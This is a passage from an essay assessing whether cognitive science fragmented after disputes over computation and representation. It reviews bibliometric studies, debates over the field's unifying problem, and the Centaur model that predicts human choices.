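The fifth claim is the one the best dynamical models support. How much it matters depends on whether coordinating one's fingers counts as thinking. If it does, the computational theory is false of some thinking; otherwise, a computational theorist can accept the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model without giving up any part of the theory.

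Accepting the last claim would mean abandoning what the founders of cognitive science most plausibly agreed on, and few people went that far. Van Gelder himself counted only a small but influential group of dynamicists who found they could do without representations, and only for their particular purposes.

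## Did the theoretical disputes cause cognitive science to fragment?

People who worry about cognitive science tend to claim both that the field is fragmented and that it fragmented because its members lost the theory they used to share. An essay on the website Brewminate comes close to making the second claim. It attributes the field's early unity to the notion of information processing, taken from the digital computer, and suggests that rival notions may now be dividing the field. But a field can be fragmented for other reasons. Its members may have left for better jobs, or they may never have been closely connected.

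### What Núñez and colleagues counted

The best-known evidence of fragmentation comes from a 2019 article by Núñez and colleagues, which uses four indicators. Two are the departments where authors in the journal *Cognitive Science* work and the pattern of citations between that journal and others. The other two are the subjects in which university teachers of cognitive science took their doctorates and the courses that students take for a degree in the field.

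The authorship figures cover all 1,020 articles that the journal had published since 2000, and the citation figures cover 2000, 2007 and 2014. Both suggested that psychology had largely absorbed the field. The universities, by contrast, did not agree on what a student of cognitive science should learn, and their staff came from different mixtures of disciplines. In *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, Schunn (2019) gives the examples of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, which leaned towards psychology, Johns Hopkins, which leaned towards linguistics, and Central European University, which leaned towards neuroscience. Anthropology, one of the six disciplines on the Sloan committee's map, had almost disappeared. Bender (2019) notes in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* that the doctoral programmes had no teachers with a background in anthropology and no compulsory course in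 it.

Núñez and colleagues interpreted these results in Lakatos's terms. They wrote that the hard core of cognitive science had been "progressively challenged and to some extent refuted from within", and that the field's members had not built a robust protective belt around it. They therefore considered cognitive science an unsuccessful research programme.

Bender points out that the article makes two complaints, a lack of diversity and a lack of integration. These need different evidence. A journal whose authors were all psychologists could still be coherent, so psychology's dominance is not in itself fragmentation. The university data are more direct evidence of fragmentation, but they describe only the staff and courses of the time, so they cannot show that universities had ever agreed on a curriculum.

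### Objections to the data

Schunn's main technical objection is to how Núñez and colleagues analysed citations. They used hierarchical cluster analysis, which groups the journals with the most similar citations, then groups the groups, until all the journals form a single tree with each journal on one branch. Suppose a journal exchanges 40% of its citations with psychology, 30% with computer science and 30% with linguistics. The analysis may well put it on the psychology branch, and the tree won't show that most of its citations link it to other disciplines. A journal that connected several disciplines could therefore look as if one of them had absorbed it.

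Schunn prefers maps, which can show links in several directions, and reproduces one from 2010 on which cognitive science has its own place, connected to many disciplines. Schunn also sees a trend in the trees that does not fit absorption. Between 2000 and 2014, the core cognitive science journals clustered more strongly and moved further from the traditional cognitive psychology journals. Schunn's objections are a good reason to distrust the citation trees, but they don't affect the authorship and university figures. Schunn accepts that cognitive psychology has always been the most prominent discipline in the field.

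Bender looked at the Cognitive Science Society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which organises most of its articles into special topics. Of the 442 contributions to these topics from 2009 to 2018, 12% dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. But the journal's editors have instructions to recruit neglected work. Bender's figures therefore show that such work exists and that the society wants it, but not that anthropologists would have contributed without being invited.

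Bender is more convincing about the limits of counting citations. In 2008 *Cognitive Science* published an article by Astuti and Harris that cited 51 sources. More than half were anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals, partly because anthropologists like to publish in books. An analysis of citations between journals would miss almost all of this anthropology.

Psychology also appears to have a larger share of the leading journals than of the cognitive science literature as a whole. *What Does the Bibliometrics of an Interdisciplinary Field Tell Us?* found 4,711 cognitive science publications in the Web of Science database up to 2017. About two-thirds counted as social science, and 41% of those as psychology, or roughly 27% of the total. *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* (Abburu and Mukherjee, 2024) found that from 2012 to 2022, 57% of first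 authors in the leading journals *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition* worked in psychology departments, compared with 59% in *Psychological Science*, a flagship psychology journal. One study classified publications and the other classified departments, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real difference.

### Objections to the standard

Several commentators thought Núñez and colleagues had applied the wrong test. Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science*, argues that Lakatos's criterion for a successful research programme is not appropriate for judging an entire discipline. A discipline usually contains several programmes, and some can degenerate while others do well.

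Schunn suspects that the standard comes from physics, where introductory courses mostly teach material more than a century old that no school of thought disputes. Hermann Ebbinghaus was studying forgetting in 1880, and cognitive psychologists still disagree about whether its main cause is that memories decay or that they interfere with one another. By that standard, cognitive psychology has failed too. Bender doubts that a random sample of biologists would agree on their questions and methods any more than cognitive scientists do.

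Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, concedes that the field may have no uncontested hard core, but thinks the challenges to the idea of the mind as computation improved the field's foundations by adding the relations between minds and their environments. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, reject the criteria altogether and describe the field as thriving.

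In 2020 the critics replied that the crucial distinction was between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work, and that cognitive science had only ever been multidisciplinary. They repeated that it had no coherent conceptual core or consistent curriculum. This is a fair answer to anyone who points to the variety of people at the society's conferences, since a field can attract people from many disciplines without integrating their work. But it makes the causal claim harder to defend, because if the disciplines were never integrated, the refutation of a shared theory cannot have caused them to fragment.

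The four indicators also don't measure what anyone believes about the mind. An author in a psychology department could follow Newell and Simon or could be a dynamicist who rejects mental representations. The same data could therefore have come from a field whose members all still believed that the mind works by manipulating symbols, although Núñez and colleagues present the data as support for the Lakatosian verdict.

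### What each cause would predict

To test the causal claim, we need to know when people drifted apart and who they were. The main explanations make different predictions:

| Possible cause | Who should drift away | When |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the shared theory | People on one side of a dispute, whatever their discipline | Soon after the dispute begins |
| The number of psychologists | Nobody has to leave, but psychologists outnumber everyone else | Gradually, as psychologists join |
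| Better outlets and jobs for AI researchers | Computer scientists on all sides | When the outlets and jobs appear |
| A field that was never integrated | Nobody, because the missing disciplines were always missing | No particular time |

The relevant dates for the theory are 1986, when Rumelhart and McClelland presented their past-tense network, and the mid-1990s, when van Gelder and others challenged the idea that minds compute. The Bayesian dispute of 2010 and 2011 is less likely to have caused a split over the theory, since both sides accepted that idea.

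### When computer scientists left

Schunn and colleagues coded the references in the journal *Cognitive Science* for three years in each of three periods. The largest early change was in computer science, whose share of references fell by 40% between the first period (1977 to 1981) and the second (1984 to 1988). They note that this drop coincided with the creation of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

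The decline also roughly coincided with the revival of connectionism, but the dates fit the new association better. The years coded for the second period were 1984, 1986 and 1988. If the three years had similar numbers of references, a fall that came entirely in 1988 could have lowered the average by at most a third. The actual fall was larger, so at least part of it must have come by 1986, too early for a reaction to the past-tense model. The share of computer science then partly recovered in the third period, from 1991 to 1995, when computer scientists' influence should have been lowest if the dispute over symbols had driven them away.

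People in AI didn't stop reading the journal *Cognitive Science* either. *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science* (2009) counts 442 citations to it in 1988, the year of Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack on connectionism. Of these, 111 came from AI journals, more than from any of the other four groups of journals.

A second, later decline appears in figures that Gentner reports, which Cooper compiled from the disciplines authors listed when submitting papers to *Cognitive Science*. The share listing AI or computer science fell from 25.3% in the early years of the record, which starts in 2002, to 11.6% in 2015 to 2019. Over the same period, psychology fell from 78.0% to 70.7% and linguistics rose from 21.3% to 25.2%. The percentages total more than 100, so authors must have been able to list more than one discipline.

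The figures are shares, so they don't prove that fewer computer scientists submitted papers. If total submissions had grown by a factor of 2.2, the same number of AI papers would have produced the same fall. Still, computer science's share halved relative to psychology's, which needs explaining. Gentner suggests that many AI researchers now work in industry on projects that don't require them to think about the nature of cognition. This is plausible and fits the timing of the AI industry's growth, but Gentner gives no figures for how many of the journal's former authors moved to industry.

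In *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019), both computer scientists, offer a more general explanation, which is that the disciplines have different goals. The society describes its members' common goal as understanding the human mind, which is also the goal of cognitive psychologists. Someone who wants to build an intelligent machine has less reason to attend. On this explanation, computer scientists gradually left because they did not share the problem.

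The theoretical disputes could still have contributed indirectly. An AI researcher who stopped believing that people and machines solve problems in similar ways would have had less reason to read psychology, and so less interest in the human mind as a problem. The submission figures cannot rule this out, because they don't show whether AI researchers changed their views before or after changing jobs.

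### The disciplines that never came

Linguists hardly took part in cognitive science even in its early years, so loss of the theory is a poor explanation for their absence. Many linguists thought of grammar as rules operating on symbols. If the shared theory had drawn them in, they should have been present early and left when others gave up on symbols. Schunn and colleagues found that linguistics supplied about 12% of the references in *Cognitive Science* but only about 2% of the first authors. They also checked a leading linguistics journal, *Linguistic Inquiry*, for the years 1980, 1987 and 1994. Its main articles did not cite *Cognitive Science* in any of those years, while articles in *Psychological Review* regularly did. One journal cannot represent all of linguistics, but the lack of citations in 1980 came well before the dispute over the past tense.

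Philosophers and neuroscientists were also rare among the journal's authors from the beginning, and up to 2002 nobody from an anthropology department seems to have been a first author there. We would expect this if the field had never been integrated beyond psychology and computer science.

Schunn and colleagues tested whether these disciplines were too small to make much difference and found that they mostly were not. Databases for 1990 to 1995 listed about as many conference papers in philosophy as in psychology, and over 25% more in linguistics. The Society for Neuroscience's conference attracted about 40,000 people when attendance at the Cognitive Science Society's meeting had settled at about 500. Size is a better explanation for anthropology, since Bender estimates that psychology has ten to a hundred times as many potential contributors.

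The number of psychologists matters more for explaining how the balance changed among those who did take part. Gentner counted authors in the first two issues of *Cognitive Science* at ten-year intervals. The share who were psychologists rose steadily, from about a quarter in 1978 to over half in 2008. The count shows no sudden change after a particular dispute, though four data points are too few to reveal one.

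Psychologists may have joined cognitive science because its theory succeeded. Abburu and Mukherjee cite a citation study by Engelen (2023), which found that cognitive psychology had largely displaced behaviourism by the late 1970s. Rosenbloom and Forbus add that computation has become more common in cognitive psychology, possibly because of cognitive science's influence. A psychologist who already thought of the mind as processing information did not need to change much to join the new field. If the theory's success did draw psychologists in, agreement on it contributed to the imbalance that Núñez and colleagues take as a sign of failure.

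Once psychologists were in the majority, their reviewing habits could have kept other disciplines out. Gentner complains that some reviewers insist every paper include an experiment on people, and warns that reviewers recognise excellent work more easily in their own area. Schunn and colleagues doubt that deliberate bias explains much, since one of them chaired the 2002 conference and saw psychology dominate despite many attempts to include other disciplines. But reviewers could exclude people without intending to. *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* (2012) suggests that interdisciplinarity may not be a stable equilibrium, and Gentner's account suggests why a small majority might grow without any change in theory.

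The journal's editors have since tried to counteract this. The Cognitive Science Society's *Welcome address from the incoming Executive Editor of the Cognitive Science Journal* announced that two philosophers and two anthropologists would join the editorial board in 2021. The change should bring in more papers from these disciplines if reviewers' standards were the obstacle, but it will make little difference if philosophers and anthropologists were never very interested.

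### Did people divide by theory?

If the disputes had split the field, we would expect people on opposite sides to have stopped publishing in the same places or working together. Connectionists did not leave the society's journal or conference. Gentner recalls that the two sides published scathing dismissals of each other and debated fiercely at the annual meeting, so both were still attending. From 1987 connectionists also had their own conference, now called NeurIPS, but they went to it in addition to the society's meeting, and it also attracted engineers with no particular interest in minds.

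Work that combined disciplines became more common during the same years. The share of articles in *Cognitive Science* that combined computer simulation with experimental data almost doubled between 1984–1988 and 1991–1995. Schunn and colleagues also counted how many disciplines supplied more than 5% of an article's references. The average was 3.4, 3.5 and 3.5 in the three periods they studied, so authors cited about as wide a range of disciplines after the connectionist challenge as before it.

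Connectionism may even have helped to bring computer simulation and psychology together. Most of the growth came from articles that simulated results somebody else had already published, as Rumelhart and McClelland did with children's past tenses. This is only a guess, because the published counts do not separate connectionist simulations from symbolic ones. But a dispute over which kind of model fits the data could plausibly lead people to build more models and compare them with more data.

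The survey of authors at the 1995 conference suggests that people were willing to put up with disagreement. Having ideas that were too different was the only frustration they reported more often when they worked across disciplines than within one. Yet 75% of those who worked across disciplines also saw different ideas as a benefit, compared with 43% of those who worked within one. Mixed teams were about as likely as single-discipline teams to call their project very successful (58% against 56%) and to have published the work elsewhere three years later (61% against 63%). The survey covered only people whose collaborations had lasted long enough to produce a paper, so it provides little evidence about collaborations that broke down earlier.

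Dynamical and embodied approaches are a harder case. Schunn and colleagues think the society's journal and conference tended to favour the symbolic side in the 1990s debates about situated cognition (the view that thinking depends on its setting). Dissenters who felt unwelcome might have gone elsewhere. Bender's figures give some support to this. Words related to embodiment were among the ten most common subjects in the special topics of *Topics in Cognitive Science*, but they did not appear in the titles and keywords of the prize-winning or otherwise selected conference papers that the journal reprinted. Embodied approaches may therefore have depended on invitations. However, only 53 conference papers were reprinted, and 17 of them came from a conference on computational modelling. At least one prominent dissenter, James Greeno, also stayed. He argued for the situated side and was the lead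 author of a 1998 editorial statement on the society's efforts to include more disciplines.

The boundaries between rival journals mostly follow disciplines. According to Schunn and colleagues, most of the possible pairs of disciplines within cognitive science, which they call "micro cognitive sciences", have their own journal, such as *Computational Linguistics* or the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*. A symbolist who studies brain damage would probably send papers to the same journal as a connectionist who studies it, and to a different journal from a symbolist who studies grammar.

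Abburu and Mukherjee did find what they describe as fragmentation by method. They linked two keywords whenever an article listed both, then calculated each resulting network's density, the share of possible links that exist. Density was 0.14% for two psychology journals, 0.11% for *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition*, and 0.09% for the society's conference. They interpret the conference's low density as a sign that its contributors concentrate on separate subfields.

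But density tends to fall as a network grows. In all three networks, the average keyword had about eight links, which is 0.14% of the 5,695 keywords in the psychology network and 0.09% of the 8,790 in the conference network. The difference in density therefore reflects the number of keywords, and the conference had more because it published more papers. The clusters within the networks are more informative. They formed around topics and methods, such as eye tracking and computational modelling, which makes a split along theoretical lines look less likely, although authors don't usually choose keywords to show which theory they hold.

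The strongest remaining argument that theoretical disputes had an effect concerns university departments. Schunn suggests that psychologists who think much of our knowledge is innate will find natural partners in linguistics, while those who think we learn most of it will find them in computer science. Departments founded by people with different views would then hire from different disciplines and teach different courses, which could help explain why there is no common curriculum. Schunn offers this as a possibility and gives no figures on what founders believed. Even if it is right, the disagreement about innate knowledge is older than cognitive science, so the field would have begun with a theoretical division rather than lost a shared theory.

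The move from cognitive psychology to cognitive neuroscience, which was separate from these disputes, offers a comparison. Some philosophers have called it a revolution. Petrovich and Viola (2022), in *The "cognitive neuroscience revolution" is not a (Kuhnian) revolution*, looked in publication data for signs of a paradigm shift, including incompatible views of what exists, and concluded that the move was not a revolution in Kuhn's sense. Evidently, a field can greatly change how it studies the mind without splitting into old and new schools.

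### Do researchers share a concept of representation?

Even if the disputes had little effect on who worked with whom, they could have reduced agreement on concepts. Representation is the obvious concept to check, because the strongest claim the founders plausibly shared is that minds compute over representations. Favela and Machery, in *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, discuss their survey of researchers in several disciplines, in which neuroscientists and psychologists appeared uncertain about what kinds of brain activity involve representation.

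This is good evidence that conceptual unity is low today. If people who use the word "representation" every day are unsure when it applies, the claim that the mind computes over representations cannot unite them very strongly. The same finding is weaker evidence that the disputes caused the low unity. A split between two schools should produce two groups who each apply the word confidently but differently, as van Gelder and Bechtel did with the steam governor. We would also expect general uncertainty if nobody had ever defined the word very precisely, and there is no comparable survey of what researchers meant by it in the field's early years.

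The disputes almost certainly reduced agreement about what information processing meant. By the mid-1990s, researchers could no longer assume that a colleague who used the term meant the manipulation of symbols. But there is little sign that the disputes caused the changes in collaboration or institutions. Computer science's early decline in the field began too soon for them to explain it, there were never many linguists, and work that combined methods grew while the argument about symbols was at its height. The evidence is thinner for AI's decline in the field after 2002, and a change of theory may have been one of several reasons for it.

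A better test would follow individual researchers. Oey and colleagues' study of co-authorship analysed homophily, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves. Someone could extend their co-authorship network back to the Cognitive Science Society's first meeting in 1979 and add each author's position on symbols and representations. If shared theory had held the field together, researchers on opposite sides should have written fewer papers together after each dispute began, even if they stayed in the same discipline and job.

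## What holds cognitive science together now?

Cognitive scientists have disagreed about the nature of thinking for forty years, and psychologists dominate their main journal, but people from several disciplines still attend the same annual meeting. Some think a common question holds the field together. Others point to a common method, or argue that one field can contain several rival traditions. A few have concluded that the disciplines now share only the name "cognitive science".

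### One problem and six languages

Goldstone argues that cognitive science has a subject of its own because it asks what minds are, where they come from and how they work. These questions come with some theory. Goldstone's central notion is the agent, a system with goals, including survival, that builds up knowledge and uses it to act on the world. This notion is meant to explain why perception, memory, planning and communication tend to occur in the same systems. A dynamicist could accept most of this but might object to representation, which is also on Goldstone's list of capacities.

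Gentner compares cognitive scientists to speakers of six languages gathered to solve a common problem. Each person learns one or two of the other languages, and the group is unlikely to develop a single new one. The most productive exchanges involve two disciplines, or three at most. Goldstone also expects more from links between pairs of fields than from a consensus across all of them.

Almost any joint work would meet this standard. Six disciplines make fifteen pairs. If results never passed from one pair to another, cognitive science would be fifteen small fields with a common name, and Gentner's description would still fit each of them.

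Gentner's comparison also leaves out her own view that the field "retains its core commitment to the importance of representation and processing", with more flexibility than in 1978 about what these are. In her view, connectionism widened the idea of representation, and the extreme claim that cognition is in the environment and not in the head never became mainstream. If she is right, most people working on the shared problem also accept the broad computational theory, so her account doesn't show that the problem alone would keep them together.

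### Modelling as a common method

Modelling might unite the field even though the computational theory cannot, because people who reject the theory, such as dynamicists, can still build computational models. But many members of the field, including most of its philosophers and anthropologists, do not build models. Cooper also warned in 2019 that researchers appeared to be using computational methods less, which fits the fall in submissions from AI researchers.

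Language models may have reversed that decline, because a psychologist can now test one without building it. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) reviews many comparisons between people and foundation models, which are large pretrained models that users can adapt to different tasks. Researchers in computing, linguistics and psychology wrote the article together.

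It also explains why a shared tool doesn't guarantee agreement. Language models produce probabilities and text, whereas psychologists often measure things like reading times. To compare the two, researchers need a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which model output corresponds to which human measure. A common one is that people read a word more slowly if its surprisal is higher. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the word. In base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with probability 1/16 has a surprisal of 4.

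Larger models do not always predict reading times better. Shah and colleagues also point out that a model may fit people well under one linking hypothesis and badly under another. Two teams could therefore run the same model and disagree about whether it resembles a human reader, and they would need some theory of reading to settle the disagreement.

### Rival traditions in one field

Cooper describes cognitive science as containing multiple research traditions in Laudan's sense. *Explanations in cognitive science* (Miłkowski and Hohol, 2020) reports an argument that embodied cognition is also such a tradition, because its members disagree about whether minds use representations.

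The traditions in cognitive science seem to belong to one field because their members try to explain the same things. Because these traditions can coexist, cognitive scientists can keep disagreeing without anyone having to leave the field. But coexistence doesn't explain why the traditions belong together, since the traditions of dentistry and astronomy also coexist and nobody groups them into one field.

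Research on how an octopus grasps food with one arm and brings it to its mouth provides an example. Researchers had modeled such movements using representations, but the philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante argues that these models do not suit an animal with the octopus's nervous system and boneless arms. A more credible model describes part of the process dynamically. Carls-Diamante concludes that a full explanation needs representations for some parts of the mechanism and dynamical equations for others. Here the traditions share the problem of explaining a specific movement, which is much narrower than the question of how minds work.

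### Is only the label left?

In a philosophy blog post, *From cognitive science to the mind sciences*, Piccinini (2025) invites other philosophers to stop using the name "cognitive science". Forty-seven years after the Sloan report, a few programmes, journals and conferences have that name, but almost no departments do. Piccinini concludes that there is no such science, only several sciences of the mind, including psychiatry and behavioural biology, which the Sloan committee left off its map.

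The lack of departments is weak evidence, since people in an interdisciplinary field usually belong to a department already. The omission of psychiatry is a bigger problem for the view that a common question defines the field. Psychiatrists study how minds work and how they go wrong, so a field defined by Goldstone's question should have included them from the start. The field's boundaries must partly result from the committee's choices and the institutions that followed.

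The disciplines would still need something in common if the name changed. One of Piccinini's readers objected that the term "mind" is even less clear than "cognition". In *What future for cognitive science(s)?*, Dellantonio and Pastore trace the plural "sciences" to 1973, when Christopher Longuet-Higgins wrote of the "cognitive sciences" that research on artificial intelligence might enrich. He added that the singular might be better, because nobody could study any of these subjects in isolation. Piccinini has also argued, with Worth Boone, that cognitive science and neuroscience have become very closely connected. He objects to the idea of a single science, but he could still accept that the mind sciences have a common subject.

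### Can a field ask about cognition without defining it?

The philosopher Marco Facchin raises a more basic difficulty, which is that cognitive scientists may not mean the same thing by "cognition". According to Facchin, in *Why can’t we say what cognition is*, each tradition implies a definition of its own. For the classical tradition, cognition is computation with symbols, and for connectionists it is computation without them. Dynamicists treat it as the activity of a self-organising system, and a more recent tradition treats it as prediction by Bayesian inference. Facchin's argument runs roughly as follows:

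1. A good definition would identify everything that is cognitive and nothing else. It would tell researchers whether plants and bacteria count, which traditions to pursue and which disciplines belong in the field.
2. Researchers have to discover such a definition, because one that they simply made up would settle none of these questions.
3. The obvious place to look is cognitive science, but its traditions imply definitions that contradict one another.
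4. Nobody has good grounds for choosing one tradition over the rest.
5. So at present nobody can say what cognition is.

The fourth step needs the most support. Facchin points out that both sides can usually claim the same evidence, as van Gelder and Bechtel did with the steam governor. Arguments seldom eliminate a tradition either. Connectionism survived Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's rigorous 1969 analysis of the limits of simple networks. Defining cognition as whatever any of the traditions takes it to be would not help, because the definition would include everything researchers already study and give them no reason to change anything.

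Allen replies in *On (not) defining cognition* that cognitive scientists should be no more embarrassed about being unable to define "cognition" than biologists are about being unable to define "life". Facchin could accept this, since he also hopes that the field can develop without a definition. The comparison works best if researchers agree on the main examples, as biologists do about oak trees and mice. Cognitive scientists mostly agree on theirs. *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition* notes general agreement that perception, memory, decision-making and language are among the field's topics, but not on what cognition is.

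The term was already very broad when the field began. In 1967 the psychologist Ulric Neisser defined cognition as all the processes by which sensory input is "transformed, reduced, elaborated, stored, recovered, and used". As Neisser acknowledged, this makes every psychological phenomenon a cognitive one. Abrahamsen and Bechtel say in *History and core themes* that the idea of what is cognitive has since expanded and become more contentious.

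Researchers can share a question without sharing a definition of cognition, as long as they agree on what needs explaining. Piaget and the dynamicists had very different ideas about what infants' minds contain, but both wanted to know why infants reach for the wrong hiding place. Researchers no longer share a question when the definition determines which facts matter, as when they disagree about whether coordinating two fingers counts as thinking.

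### Integrating explanations and unifying a theory

Miłkowski and Hohol's distinction between integration and unification helps clarify what cognitive science has lost. Researchers integrate their work when results or theories from one field limit what people in another can reasonably claim. The octopus research is integrated in this sense, because facts about anatomy count against a model of how the animal controls its arm. Such cooperation may be brief and need not produce a new discipline. Unification is the more ambitious goal of a simple, systematic theory that covers the whole domain without a special assumption for each new result.

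Miłkowski and Hohol think cognitive science needs some integration to remain interdisciplinary, but they doubt that the computational theory ever unified it in the stronger sense. The theory gives researchers a common language, but it is "far too bland" to explain particular phenomena, such as why people forget a phone number.

As evidence, they cite Newell's 1973 complaint that psychologists kept discovering new effects and asking grand questions without accumulating knowledge. Most of the studies he had in mind already followed the computational theory. So even when agreement on the theory was probably at its height, it did not lead researchers to accumulate knowledge.

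### Newell's unified theories

Newell's remedy was a "unified theory of cognition", which would describe the mechanisms and representations behind all thinking. In practice, such theories take the form of cognitive architectures, which are programs with a fixed set of mechanisms for things like memory and learning. The best known are Soar, which Newell helped to develop, and ACT-R. Modellers have to use the same mechanisms for every task, which is useful because it stops them from adding a new kind of memory whenever a model fails to match experimental results.

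A 2018 review counted 84 architectures under active development, but none explains all known cognitive phenomena. Even a theory limited to laboratory tasks would have to cover at least 3,000 of them. Miłkowski and Hohol describe other obstacles. Architectures are hard to learn and almost impossible to refute as a whole, and it is often unclear which parts of the program are claims about the mind and which only make it run. Researchers also disagree about whether a good architecture is one that covers many tasks, predicts new results or resembles the brain. An architecture that did best by every standard could win general acceptance, but this seems unlikely.

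### Prediction as a grand principle

The other way to unify a field is to find a principle that applies throughout it. The most prominent recent candidate is predictive processing, or predictive coding. On this view, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain either revises it or moves the body to make the input match. Someone who expects to be holding a cup but feels nothing can conclude that the cup is not there, or reach further.

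This one principle is meant to explain both perception and action. A well-known objection is that a brain driven only to predict its input would seek out a dark, silent room. Facchin classes this among objections that rest on intuition. Proponents usually reply that people also expect food and company, so the room would soon violate their expectations. This reply is reasonable, but most of the explanation then comes from assumptions about what people expect, which the principle does not supply. Miłkowski and Hohol see the same weakness in cybernetics, some of whose followers thought that negative feedback was the deep principle of cognition. Even if those followers were right, their principle would not have explained any particular thing that people do.

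The principle also hasn't settled what cognition is. Facchin describes two groups who both accept active inference, a version of this approach, but disagree about whether bacteria think. One group takes cognition to be sophisticated reasoning about what would happen if things were different, which many living things lack. The other takes it to be a form of anticipation found in all living systems.

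### Centaur

In 2025 Binz, Akata and a large team of colleagues tried to start from data instead. Their paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, presented Centaur, a model that predicts what people will do in any experiment someone can describe in words. The team first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. They wrote up each experiment as a text that gave the instructions and then reported what a participant saw and did, such as which of two slot machines the participant chose and how many points they won.

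The team then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the participants' choices in these texts. They left its 70 billion parameters unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones. Training took about five days on a single processor.

Centaur was tested on participants and experiments kept out of its training data. Each choice was scored as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model had given it, and the scores were averaged. The table converts these averages back into probabilities, so a higher figure means a better prediction. The rows cannot be compared with one another because the experiments offered different numbers of options.

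| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A gambling task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | No model available |

For new participants, Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. This is impressive for a single model, because psychologists had designed the specialised models for particular tasks. The specialised model also did poorly in the three-option task, which shows how badly such a model can do when the task changes.

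### Is prediction enough?

Binz and colleagues call a model that predicts behaviour in any domain an important step towards a unified theory, which they leave for future research. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) think it is a step in the wrong direction, because a unified theory has to propose mechanisms, such as a kind of memory that decays, and Centaur proposes none. They describe Centaur as a path towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition".

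Their best argument is that a theory rules out some kinds of behavior. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember events better as time passes, or to recall long lists more easily than short ones. If the training data showed people doing either, a model like Centaur would presumably learn to predict it. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, like the people in an earlier study, was much better at predicting the moves of human players than those of artificial ones (64% against 35%). This suggests that the trained model has picked up something specific to people, but it does not answer the objection, because the same method would have produced a different model from different data.

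One of the weaker criticisms, from Orr and colleagues, is that Centaur has about 7,000 times as many parameters as there are choices in the dataset. But Centaur's developers adjusted only about 105 million of them, or ten per choice, and tested the result on new participants. A stronger criticism from Orr and colleagues is that Centaur was given written descriptions of experiments in which people had often seen pictures or had to react quickly. Nobody had tested whether people would behave the same way when given the written versions.

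Centaur's designers also tried to show how prediction could lead to explanation. In one experiment, participants read four experts' ratings of two products and chose one. A language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted choices better than earlier theories but worse than Centaur. Among the choices that only Centaur had predicted, the team found that people sometimes followed the more reliable expert even without a tie. When they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the new model fitted the data about as well as Centaur and was easy to understand. This is a real gain in explanation, but only for one task. Repeating the process for other experiments could produce a large collection of specialised models, which is what Newell wanted to get away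 from.

Work in 2026 has continued in both directions. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes successors to Centaur that draw on surveys, social media and the literature of behavioural science. It also reports that GeCCo, which uses a language model to write cognitive models as readable programs, produced models that matched or beat Centaur. If this holds for many tasks, researchers can get accurate predictions without giving up understandable models. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that a model can fit behaviour well without explaining it. They recommend changing the model's design or training and checking which changes destroy the fit, since this can show which features the fit depends on.

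### A field built on a problem?

Cognitive science is now closer to a field built on a shared problem than it was at the time of the Sloan report. Most members probably still accept a loose version of the computational theory, but it no longer determines what form an explanation should take. When researchers from rival traditions work on the same thing, it is usually a particular puzzle, such as how children learn the past tense or how an octopus moves its arm. These puzzles are better candidates for what holds the field together than the general question of how minds work, since psychiatrists ask that question too.

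However, researchers can share a puzzle without agreeing on what would solve it. Binz and colleagues count accurate prediction across many experiments as progress towards a theory of the mind, while Orr and colleagues count it only if it comes with an account of the mechanism. More data would not settle this disagreement, because both groups already accept that Centaur predicts people's choices well.

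## How can a problem coordinate disciplines that share no theory?

A theory can give researchers reasons to use one another's results, as the chromosome theory did for geneticists and cytologists. It is less obvious how a problem could do this, especially when researchers disagree about what would solve it, as they did over Centaur. Some philosophers of biology argue that a problem can organise work across disciplines if it divides into connected questions and researchers know what an adequate answer must include.

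### Problem agendas

In *Evolution and Development* (2024), the philosopher Alan Love uses "problem agenda" to mean a set of related research questions that no one discipline can answer alone. "How did birds come to have feathers?" is an agenda, unlike the single question "When did the first bird live?", because answering it requires finding out whether birds' ancestors had something equivalent, what changed in their embryos, and what the earliest feathers did for the animals that had them. Each agenda has criteria of adequacy, or standards for what a satisfactory answer must include.

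Darden and Maull had already noted that researchers turn to other fields for questions they cannot answer themselves. Brigandt, in *Beyond Reduction and Pluralism*, argues that a problem can also determine how they collaborate. Each component question requires particular methods, so the questions determine which disciplines can contribute. The relations between the questions determine how the results fit together, because researchers often need the answer to one before they can properly ask another. The problem's criteria of adequacy let them reject an answer as incomplete, even if everything in it is true.

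In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam ranked the sciences by the size of the things they study, from microphysics up to sociology, and expected the lower sciences to explain the higher ones. Brigandt accepts the ranking by size but thinks the most important discipline for an explanation depends on what researchers want to explain, so no discipline is more fundamental than the others for every purpose.

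### How a new structure arises

Love and Brigandt's main example is evolutionary novelty. On a common definition, a novelty is a structure that has no counterpart in the ancestral species or elsewhere in the same animal. Candidates include feathers, the jaws of vertebrates and the limbs of land animals, which evolved from the fins of fish. The disciplines contribute different parts of the explanation:

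| Discipline | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Phylogenetics | The branch of the evolutionary tree on which the structure appeared |
| Palaeontology | Fossils of ancestors and intermediate forms, with their dates |
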